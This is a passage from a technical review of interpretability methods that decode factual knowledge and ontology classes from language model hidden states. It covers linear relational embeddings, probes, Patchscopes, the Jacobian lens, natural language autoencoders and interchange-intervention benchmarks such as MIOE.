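Earlier work had shown that two equivalent models of the same size must differ by such a matrix if they meet a "diversity condition", which requires that the hidden states, and the differences between output vectors, each span the whole space. Otherwise, some parts of a hidden state never affect any word's score, and these parts can differ between models in arbitrary, even nonlinear ways. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that fail the condition and to models of different sizes. They require that the relation's linearity involve only the parts that affect the scores. Formally, $\Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{N}$ and $\Gamma_q \subseteq \mathcal{M}$, where $\Gamma$ is the subspace in which the answer is linear, $\Gamma_q$ is the subspace the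 map uses from $f(s)$, and $\mathcal{N}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the subspaces of output vectors and hidden states that affect the scores. The diversity condition guarantees both inclusions.

Under the theorem's assumptions, linear relations reflect the probabilities a model has learned and not an arbitrary choice among equivalent ways of storing them, which rules out one sceptical explanation of linearity. However, the theorem assumes that two models share a vocabulary and match exactly, which separately trained models do not. It also does not apply directly to LREs, which start from a middle layer, whereas $f(s)$ is a final state. Finally, it does not predict which relations are linear, so it is not an alternative to explanations based on frequency or salience.

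### Measuring linearity with a trained probe

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, turned this definition into an experiment. They give the model a sentence, such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", and separately ask it for the sentence's tense. A linear probe then has to predict the model's probabilities for "past", "present" and "future" from a hidden state for the sentence alone. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution $p$ and the probe's distribution $\hat p$:

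$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} p(y \mid s_i, q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s_i, q)}{\hat p(y \mid s_i)}$$

This criterion is stricter than faithfulness because the probe has to match the model's confidence as well as its top answer. It also needs no recorded objects.

The tests covered four properties of sentences in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The probe agreed closely with both models on tense and on whether a statement is true, with F1 scores of about 0.90 or higher. For the language of a sentence, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Subjectivity was less linear in Llama, with a score of 0.88. There was little to test in Gemma, because it gave nearly the same subjectivity answer for every sentence.

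In Llama, the probe could already predict the answers about language and tense from early layers, while its scores for truth and subjectivity peaked in the middle layers. Gemma was more sensitive to wording than Llama. Asking about a sentence's language in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese lowered Gemma's score by 12.5 points on average, while in Llama only Italian made a difference, of 6.7 points. Changing the answers to the truth question from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" affected Gemma, especially in early layers, but not Llama. Hernandez and colleagues had found that wording hardly mattered for LREs in GPT-J, where four ways of asking for a capital scored between 84% and 87%.

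Valer and colleagues report that LREs performed nearly as well as their probe only on truth, and conclude that LREs miss linear structure. They may be right, but the probe had thousands of training sentences while an LRE uses a handful, and the two methods needed different prompts. The four properties have between 2 and 20 possible answers, so the results are weak evidence about relations such as father and CEO, for which an LRE has to choose among hundreds of names.

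### Linear relations and invented subjects

An affine map gives an output for any input, so it would return a country even for a landmark that doesn't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that language models make up answers this way. They asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The models should have declined to answer, but one response placed the fictitious Tedoso Hall in the United States. The models gave answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

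To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues fit a map by ridge regression and compute how much closer, in cosine similarity, it brings a subject's vector to its object's. Across relations, this measure agrees well with LRE faithfulness (0.86 to 0.90), but not in every case. In one of their examples, the constellation relation scores 0.92, almost as high as the country of a landmark, although LREs do poorly on it. Constellations have similar vectors, so a map that returned the average constellation for every star would raise the similarity a lot. The measure may therefore partly reflect how alike the possible answers are, and models may guess more readily when the answers are alike. Lu and colleagues controlled for some simple properties of the answers and still found an effect, but they acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two.

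Models can also guess the answer for relations that are not linear. Chanin and colleagues note that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost anyone with the surname Eastwood, including people who don't exist, even though "father" is among the least linear relations in the dataset. This makes it harder to use LREs to extract knowledge, because a perfectly faithful map would reproduce the model's guesses along with its stored facts.

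## Decoding activations into triples at each layer

Each linear relational embedding gives objects for only one relation. Other methods have a language model describe a hidden state in words, so the description can mention any entity or relation.

### Reading a vector with a second prompt

Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes ordinary text, such as a sentence about Amsterdam, and researchers save the hidden state at the last token of "Amsterdam". In the second run, the prompt contains a placeholder, such as the "x" in "x is in the country of". Researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one and let the model continue the text. If it outputs "the Netherlands", they have decoded the object of a triple. Causal tracing also moves vectors between runs, but it uses the same prompt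 in each.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) explains that the second run needs no training if it uses the same model as the first. Otherwise, an affine map has to translate between the two models' hidden states. A related method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the second model to answer questions about activations and gives it every token's hidden state at a layer.

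### A graph for every layer

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, use the same idea to produce a small knowledge graph for each layer. They first ask Llama 2 7B to fact-check a claim by labeling it true or false and listing supporting facts as logical predicates, such as AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare). Meanwhile, they save the hidden states of the claim's tokens at every layer.

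The patch replaces only one vector, so they have to combine the tokens of the claim:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the last token of each noun and verb, and 0 for every other token. For "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", the sum includes vectors from words such as "Matilda", "moved" and "Germany". Including every token made the results worse.

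The second prompt contains three worked examples of fact-checking, followed by the letter "x" where the next claim should be. Bronzini and colleagues replace the input vector of "x" with the sum, and the model writes a new label and new predicates. Simple rules then turn AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare) into (Hamlet, author of, William Shakespeare), and IsPlay(Hamlet) into (Hamlet, is, play). They had tried asking for triples directly, but this gave more isolated facts that were mostly about the subject. Repeating the second run with the sum from each layer gives a graph that changes with depth. For the claim about Matilda, it changes like this:

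| Layer | Decoded facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mexico is a country in North America |
| 4–5 | Mary Queen of Scots was a queen from Scotland |
| 6 | "Empress Willy" of Germany lived from 970 to 1030 |
| 8 | Empress Matilda of England lived from 1102 to 1167 |
| 10 | She was the daughter of Henry I and the wife of Henry of Anjou |
| 11–12 | She was the wife of "Henry V of England" |
| 16 | She was born in England, moved to Germany and died there |
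| 17–19 | She was born in England, moved to Germany and died in England |
| 20–23 | Empress Theodora lived in Byzantium |
| 24–32 | None (the model replies that it does not understand) |

The dates and the father are right, but several of the other triples are wrong, since Matilda married the Holy Roman Emperor Henry V and Geoffrey of Anjou, and died in Rouen. Bronzini and colleagues see a general pattern in such sequences. The first three layers mostly resolve names and give valid output only 40% of the time. Layers 5 to 21 contain detailed facts about the entities, and the last six layers give unstructured text more than 90% of the time. Some of that text is about the Beatles, who appear in the last worked example of the second prompt.

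Adding the vectors together may also lose information about who did what, because the sum is the same in any order. The vector for a later word can still reflect the words before it, though. For the claim "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book", layers 9 to 14 gave (The Joker, killed by, Batman), which has the wrong killer and the wrong victim.

Bronzini and colleagues tested 1,000 claims from FEVER, which contains general factual claims, and 400 from CLIMATE-FEVER, which covers climate change. In the first run, the model's labels had a ROC AUC of 0.68 on FEVER and 0.74 on CLIMATE-FEVER, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model labeled too many claims false. Its accuracy on FEVER was 58%, while labeling every claim true would have scored 73%.

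On FEVER, the label decoded from a layer matched the first run's label at an average of 54% of layers when that label was "true", but only 14% when it was "false". The figures for CLIMATE-FEVER were 49% and 10%. A second run that produced "true" at 54% of layers, "false" at 14% and no valid label at the rest, regardless of the claim, would give exactly the FEVER figures. The second prompt may encourage "true" labels, since two of its three worked examples are true. The layer labels are therefore poor evidence about how the model reaches its verdict, including whether it settles on "true" earlier than on "false".

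### Did the facts come from the vector?

The triples about Matilda have a similar problem. Her move to Germany is in the claim, so decoding it shows only that the vectors preserve some of the input. Her dates are not, but the second run could have supplied them. It passes the patched vector through all of the model's layers, including the early MLPs, which Geva and colleagues found add information about a subject to its hidden state. A vector that encoded only "Empress Matilda" could therefore produce 1102 and 1167. In that case, the change between layers 6 and 8 would show when her name becomes recognisable, not when the model retrieves her dates.

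Li and colleagues tested this objection on Patchscopes and LIT, using six relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the original text alone, the same score as LIT. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though an answer counted if patching into any layer of the second run produced it. They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. This worked about as well as LIT, so a method can score high on this test without using any knowledge that the first run added.

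For a stricter test, they trained the target model, whose activations they wanted to decode, on facts about invented people. The decoder was a separate copy that either had or had not learned about such people. The ranges cover six attributes, such as country and favourite food:

| Target trained on the facts | Decoder trained on the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
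| Yes | Yes | 18–47% | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 24–50% | 12–45% |

A faithful decoder would do well in the first two rows and fail in the third, but the scores depended on the decoder's own training. The test exaggerates this dependence somewhat, for two reasons. The answers were invented words, which an untrained decoder was unlikely to produce even if the vector contained the fact. A trained decoder had learned at most ten possible answers to each question, so it could guess some of them. A version with ordinary answers, shuffled among the people, avoids the first problem. LIT still scored no more than 8% on any attribute, and the decoder matched the unshuffled answers better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

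*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examines the same risk when the target and decoder are the same model. It uses nouns that the model already associates with a particular colour, gender, culture or age, and these associations can override the information in the patched vector. For instance, if a text described a blue banana, the second run might still describe it as yellow.

Three controls would help separate the two sources of facts in Bronzini and colleagues' graphs:

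- Put the claim's nouns and verbs into the second prompt as ordinary text. If the triples stay the same, the hidden states have added nothing.
- Switch off the early MLPs in the second run. Facts that survive were more likely in the vector already.
- Train the first model on an altered fact, such as a move to Spain, and decode its hidden states with the original model. If the claim does not mention Spain, only the vector can supply it.

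Bronzini and colleagues had no reference triples for their claims, so they could judge the decoded facts only qualitatively.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in 2026 and Rohweder and colleagues adapted for their entity lens, avoids a second run altogether. It applies a fixed matrix to a hidden state, so it has much less room to add facts than a language model that generates text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines it as

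$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\ t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the hidden state at token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one. Anthropic's researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then apply the model's usual rescaling and output matrix $W$. This gives a ranked list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

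The logit lens applies $W$ directly to a middle layer, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose the output vector for "spider" is (1, 0), but a middle layer represents spiders along (0, 1). The logit lens gives the hidden state (0, 2) a score of 0 for "spider". If the later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) on average, $J_\ell$ maps the hidden state to (2, 0), and the score is 2.

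Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers exchange two words' coordinates:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The columns of $V$ are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. After the swap, the model outputs "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

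Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the layers. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept, although the direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6".

Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about capital, language and continent, much as moving to another node in a knowledge graph leads to different linked facts. Swaps were less consistent across countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 succeeded. Doubling their strength raised that to 101.

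The lens misses a lot of what a model represents. Its active directions account for at most about 10% of the variation in hidden states, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Claude could break lines of text at the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when it was asked for the number of characters. So if "Netherlands" is missing from the list at "Amsterdam", the model may still know the fact and may even be using it.

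Outside tests suggest that the Jacobian lens is a useful but modest improvement over the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tried a similar spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that the Italian model Minerva-7B represented but suppressed. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such answers and the logit lens found 21.

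### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences instead of a word list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together at Anthropic. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

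$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The untrained verbaliser produced nonsense because the model had never received a later layer's activation as an input vector, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries of the texts behind the activations. Late layers may therefore contain factual knowledge in a form that an untrained second run cannot read, which would explain why Bronzini and colleagues got nonsense from them. Bronzini and colleagues took the nonsense as a sign that those layers contain little factual knowledge.

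Some of the descriptions passed independent checks. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA text repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They also edited a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme of a couplet about half the time.

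NLAs were right more often about a text's general theme than about names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. This is a serious limitation for building a knowledge graph, since triples state specific details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

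Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies an activation, and a false description can do that too. If a verbaliser always wrote "Belgium" for activations about the Netherlands, the reconstructor could learn the substitution and recover the activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. But a consistent mistake would survive translation, since "Belgique" would work as well as "Belgium", so this check would not catch it. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation.

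*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports the distinction between reconstruction and accuracy with experiments on Qwen3-8B. Descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period after early training, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

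Bazzani and Mossing also ran a text-only comparison like Li and colleagues'. They asked Qwen to identify a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text itself. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when both had only the text, so the text did contain the clues, and the trained verbaliser may have inferred some of the answers itself.

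### From words and sentences to triples

The Jacobian lens might list "France", "Paris" and "capital" for the same hidden state. The list does not connect them, so a reader has to supply the relation and its direction to get (France, capital, Paris). The swaps are better evidence of the relation. If replacing "France" with "China" changes the answer to a question about capitals from "Paris" to "Beijing", the model has used France as the subject of that relation. But researchers have to choose each relation to test in advance, as with a linear relational embedding.

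Many entities also have names longer than one token, which the basic lens cannot list. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend it with a method called Concept Lens. They take high-ranking tokens such as "black" and have the model complete them to candidates such as "black hole", using the original prompt as context. They then insert each candidate into a fixed, unrelated text, derive a vector from the model's hidden states, and compare it with the activation they want to decode. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the right concept was among the top ten words and phrases 37% of the time with the Jacobian lens. When they added the right concept to the candidates by hand, success rates rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens. Finding candidates is the main difficulty, and a knowledge graph could help by supplying its entity names.

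Each decoded name still has to be matched to a node. For the claim "George Lucas founded a visual effects company", Bronzini and colleagues decoded "ILM" and "Industrial Light & Magic" as two separate entities. At layer 19, the graph linked Lucas to the full name and "special effects company" to the acronym, with no path between the two pairs. They interpret this as an error in the model's knowledge, but it could also come from treating every spelling as a new node. Matching both names to the same Wikidata item would connect the pairs.

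NLA descriptions are written in sentences, so another program could extract triples from them and match the relations to Wikidata properties. If that program is a language model, it could add facts that are not in the description, as the second run in Patchscopes can. Requiring it to cite the words that support each triple would limit this, but would not remove anything the verbaliser had added. To detect the verbaliser's additions, researchers could run the procedure on activations from a model trained on altered facts and check whether the triples reflect the altered facts.

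## Testing whether the model uses the ontology class

A probe can find a class in a hidden state even if the class plays no part in the model's answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a working language model with one added neuron that has no outgoing connections and is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman. A probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron, yet deleting it would never change the output. A neuron that was active for every city could be just as irrelevant to the output. Sakata and colleagues found a milder case for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where they could usually decode the parent class but could rarely use it to change the model's answer.

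### Interchange interventions

Copying part of Australia's hidden state into a run on Amsterdam, as described earlier, is an interchange intervention. Amsterdam is the base and Australia is the source, and the expected answers depend on which part researchers copy:

| Part copied from Australia | "Amsterdam is an instance of" | "Amsterdam belongs to the country of" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | city | Netherlands |
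| Everything | country | Australia |
| Only the class | country | Netherlands |

The last row comes from a simple causal model, in which the subject determines its class and, separately, its other facts. The answer to each question depends on one of these values. If interventions on the network always give the same answers as the matching interventions on the causal model, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the answers match. It rarely reaches 100% in practice, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

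*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the first large test of whether methods can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For cities, the facts include country, language, continent and latitude. In Llama 2 7B, the best method scored 60.1% on held-out entities, compared with 40.5% for copying the whole hidden state. Some pairs of facts were much harder to separate than others. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude also changed together, but language and continent could be separated.

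### The MIOE benchmark

Zhang and colleagues adapted this test to ontologies in a benchmark called MIOE (Mechanistic Interpretability for Ontology Engineering), which draws on Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org. The instance-of part has 1,099 entities in 54 classes, such as airport, protein and video game. The subclass-of part has 1,113 narrower classes under 39 broader ones, such as bird, tool and emotion. Each class has its own auxiliary facts, such as a city's country, population and official language, which the intervention should leave unchanged.

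Let $\hat y$ be the model's answer after an intervention with base $b$ and source $s$. The three scores are

$$\text{Cause} = \text{mean}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y \in C(s)], \qquad \text{Iso} = \text{mean}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y \in V_A(b)], \qquad \text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of accepted classes for the source and $V_A(b)$ is the set of accepted answers about the base's auxiliary fact $A$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cause uses questions about the class, and Iso uses questions about the auxiliary facts. Zhang and colleagues average within each prompt template first and then across templates, so that templates with many examples do not dominate.

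The test uses only prompts that the model already answers acceptably. Qwen3-8B gave an accepted class for 94.7% of the instance-of questions and 93.0% of the subclass-of questions, but it got only 64.9% and 69.1% of the auxiliary questions right, so the filter removes about a third of the auxiliary questions.

The filter also implies a baseline Disentangle score of about 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. An intervention that changes nothing should get this score, with an Iso of 1 because every retained answer was acceptable to begin with, and a Cause close to 0 because the base and source belong to different classes. Replacing Amsterdam completely with Australia could also score 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. Only a score above 0.5 is therefore evidence that a method has separated the class from the other facts.

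### Choosing what to copy

All the methods edit the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, but they copy different parts of it.

The first method copies features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A linear classifier picks the features that best predict the class. The method then replaces the base's strengths for those features with the source's and decodes the result. The SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so decoding can damage other facts even if the classifier picked the right features.

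Differential binary masking (DBM) instead decides for each of the 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state whether to copy it:

$$h' = h_b + m \odot (h_s - h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states of the base and the source, and the mask $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for the others. Copying coordinates works well only if the model keeps the class in a separate set of coordinates.

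Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, drops that assumption. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix $W$, and copies only the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace they span:

$$h' = h_b + W^{\top}W\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts $W$ by gradient descent until the edited model outputs the source's class.

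Suppose Amsterdam is at (1, 2) and Australia at (6, 2), and the model reads the class along (0.6, 0.8) and the country along (0.8, −0.6). Amsterdam's class value is then 2.2 and its country value is −0.4. With $W = (0.6, 0.8)$, DAS moves Amsterdam to (2.8, 4.4), which raises its class value to 5.2, the same as Australia's, and leaves its country value at −0.4. A mask that copied only the first coordinate would move Amsterdam to (6, 2). Its class value would also be 5.2, but its country value would rise to 3.6.

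DBM and DAS train only on class questions. Their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train on auxiliary questions, for which the correct output is the model's original answer for the base input.

Zhang and colleagues used very large subspaces in MIOE, with 1,024 or 2,048 directions at a single layer, a quarter or half of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues got good results with about 4%. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the subspace size during training. Without results for smaller subspaces, it is unclear how much of the hidden state Qwen needs to represent a class.

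### Results in Qwen3-8B

The table gives the best results on held-out subjects, with Cause, Iso and Disentangle in that order:

| Method | Instance of | Subclass of |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.472 / 0.352 / 0.412 | 0.584 / 0.210 / 0.397 |
| DBM | 0.441 / 0.409 / 0.425 | 0.528 / 0.334 / 0.431 |
| MDBM | 0.418 / 0.469 / 0.443 | 0.491 / 0.389 / 0.440 |
| DAS | 0.589 / 0.579 / 0.584 | 0.509 / 0.483 / 0.496 |
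| MDAS | 0.527 / 0.658 / 0.592 | 0.496 / 0.530 / 0.513 |
| DAS, four layers | 0.577 / 0.756 / 0.667 | 0.537 / 0.513 / 0.525 |
| MDAS, four layers | 0.590 / 0.741 / 0.666 | 0.537 / 0.593 / 0.565 |

Learned subspaces did best, and MDAS scored about the same on held-out prompts (0.587 for instance-of and 0.542 for subclass-of). The methods ranked the same in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Even so, the best setting for instance-of failed to produce the new class 42% of the time and disturbed an auxiliary fact 24% of the time. The subclass-of score barely exceeded 0.5 at a single layer.

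The SAE scores may understate what SAEs can do. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs only on activations from the benchmark's training prompts and gave them at most 16,384 features. The ready-made SAEs that Winnicki and colleagues used have about four times as many.

Changing the class (measured by Cause) trades off against preserving the other facts (Iso). Training on auxiliary questions raised Iso by 0.081 on average but lowered Cause by 0.052. In some settings, copying more of the representation raised Cause but lowered Iso. DAS's highest Cause for instance-of was 0.633, with 2,048 directions at layer 13, but Iso was only 0.425 there.

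The balance also depends on the layer. Cause was low in the earliest layers and highest around the middle layers. In late layers, Iso was often high while Cause could fall close to zero. The late drop in Cause fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, because by then attention has already extracted information from the subject's hidden state, so editing that state is too late to change the answer.

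Late layers also raise a problem with the reported scores. An edit to the output of the last layer cannot affect any later token, so it should score 0.5 with any method. Zhang and colleagues searched all 36 layers, yet their best scores for SAEs and masks are well below 0.5. This may be because some prompts end with the subject's name, or because the scoring is stricter than the filter. Until someone measures the score of an unedited model, the distance from 0.5 is weak evidence, although the ranking of the methods does not depend on that measurement.

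With a four-layer window, the method learns a separate subspace for each of four neighbouring layers and edits the layers in order, so each edit after the first starts from a state that the previous one has changed. For DAS on instance-of, the best window was layers 24 to 27, and the whole gain came from Iso. With the total fixed at 1,024 directions, four layers did better than two on instance-of, and both did better than one, so the number of directions does not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant computation is spread over several layers.

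The results differed greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. Airports, countries, currencies and universities were relatively easy to change without disturbing other facts, while food, material, body of water and biological process were hard. Mostly the same classes were easy or hard in both sizes of Qwen. Zhang and colleagues point out that the easy classes have regular sets of facts, such as an airport's location and code, whereas the hard ones are broad and varied.

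In Qwen3-8B, a class that was easy to overwrite was not necessarily a good source. The rankings of classes on these two measures correlated at only 0.27 for instance-of and −0.08 for subclass-of. Some pairs of classes also worked much better in one direction than the other. Turning an animal into an academic journal scored 0.742, but the reverse scored 0.194. If the model kept the class in a separate slot, direction should matter little. The median gap between directions was 0.13 to 0.18, which is weak evidence against such a slot. Pairs could qualify with only five examples of each kind in each direction, and at that sample size chance alone would produce a median gap of about 0.15.

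### Entangled knowledge or coarse methods

Zhang and colleagues leave open two explanations for the partial separation. The model may represent a class and other facts about its members in overlapping ways, or the class may be separable but the search methods too imprecise to isolate it.

The low scores are at least partly due to the methods. Moving from masks to subspaces raised the instance-of score from 0.425 to 0.584, and editing four layers raised it to 0.667, so the earlier scores did not reflect a limit in the model. However, Huang and colleagues found that all five of their supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs of facts, which is easier to explain if the facts overlap in the model. But all five make linear edits at one layer and one token, so the poor results could instead come from a limitation the methods share.

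The test's causal model may also be wrong, because it treats a subject's class as independent of its other facts, while in an ontology the class helps determine which facts apply. MIOE's auxiliary facts for a city include its head of government, which is usually a mayor for a city and a prime minister or president for a country. If Qwen used the class to look up this fact, changing Amsterdam's class to country should change the answer, which would lower Iso. The problem is worse for subclass-of, where the auxiliary facts about birds include the parent taxon. No consistent model could make the sparrow a kind of mammal and keep its parent taxon the same. A low Iso could mean that the model does reason from the class. Scoring these facts separately from ones that the class does not constrain would show how often this happens.

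Testing the methods on a network with a known structure would help distinguish between the first two explanations. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, for example, store each subject as a sum of codes for separate facts. If DAS scored only 0.67 on a network like that, the method would be the more likely cause of the low scores in Qwen.

### Can a learned subspace create the effect?

DAS searches for a subspace that changes the answer, so it may find one that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input:

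$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first hidden unit has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying only the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the intervention had copied the third unit. The copied component differs between the two inputs only because of the first unit, and it changes the output only through the second, which the network never uses on its own.

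They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. A direction that DAS learned inside one MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and copying the entire MLP activation slightly increased the preference. A direction learned in the residual stream, by contrast, reversed the preference with or without the corresponding part. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed at that token must pass through it.

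Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third unit in the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, fails the same test. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training this way may produce a direction that only returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

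MIOE addresses both concerns fairly well. It edits the residual stream, trains on more than 55,000 instance-of pairs for Cause alone, and tests on new subjects. But the new subjects belong to the same 54 classes, so DAS could have learned to trigger those 54 class names without finding a general representation of class. Holding out whole classes would be a harder test.

The edits in MIOE are also linear, which matters because unrestricted nonlinear maps can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this under fairly weak assumptions. In its experiments on the two-names task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the trained model.

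Even a linear map can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that it can link the unused gender neuron to a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are", so the intervention makes the model appear to choose the verb by gender. They found such false features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. In MIOE, a false feature would need one direction that separates cities from countries and another that makes the later layers output class names. A high Iso would not rule this out, because a direction that affected only answers about class would leave "Netherlands" in place.

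A control would train DAS on an arbitrary rule that the model is unlikely to use, such as calling every European subject a river and every other subject a currency. If DAS did as well on held-out subjects with this rule as with the real classes, a Cause of 0.59 would be poor evidence that Qwen uses the class.

Interventions can also put the model into states that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with hidden states that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They measured such shifts for SAEs, DAS and a simpler method. The shifts are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can activate normally inactive pathways. An extra training term kept the edited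 states closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained DAS without such a term.

Even a genuine effect may come from something other than the class. The original DAS study found a representation of lexical entailment, the relation by which "dog" implies "animal", that passed the intervention test perfectly, but further analysis showed that it consisted of representations of the individual words. Similarly, the subspace that makes the model treat Amsterdam as a country could carry the identity of Australia, from which later layers infer the class. This is plausible when the subspace takes up a quarter or half of the hidden state. Swaps within a class would test this, since copying the subspace from Rotterdam to Amsterdam should change nothing if it carries only the class. However, MIOE pairs only subjects from different classes.

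## How much stored knowledge the projections recover

A projection can match the knowledge graph, match the model's own answers, or recover facts that the model stores but does not state. It can score high on one of these and low on another.

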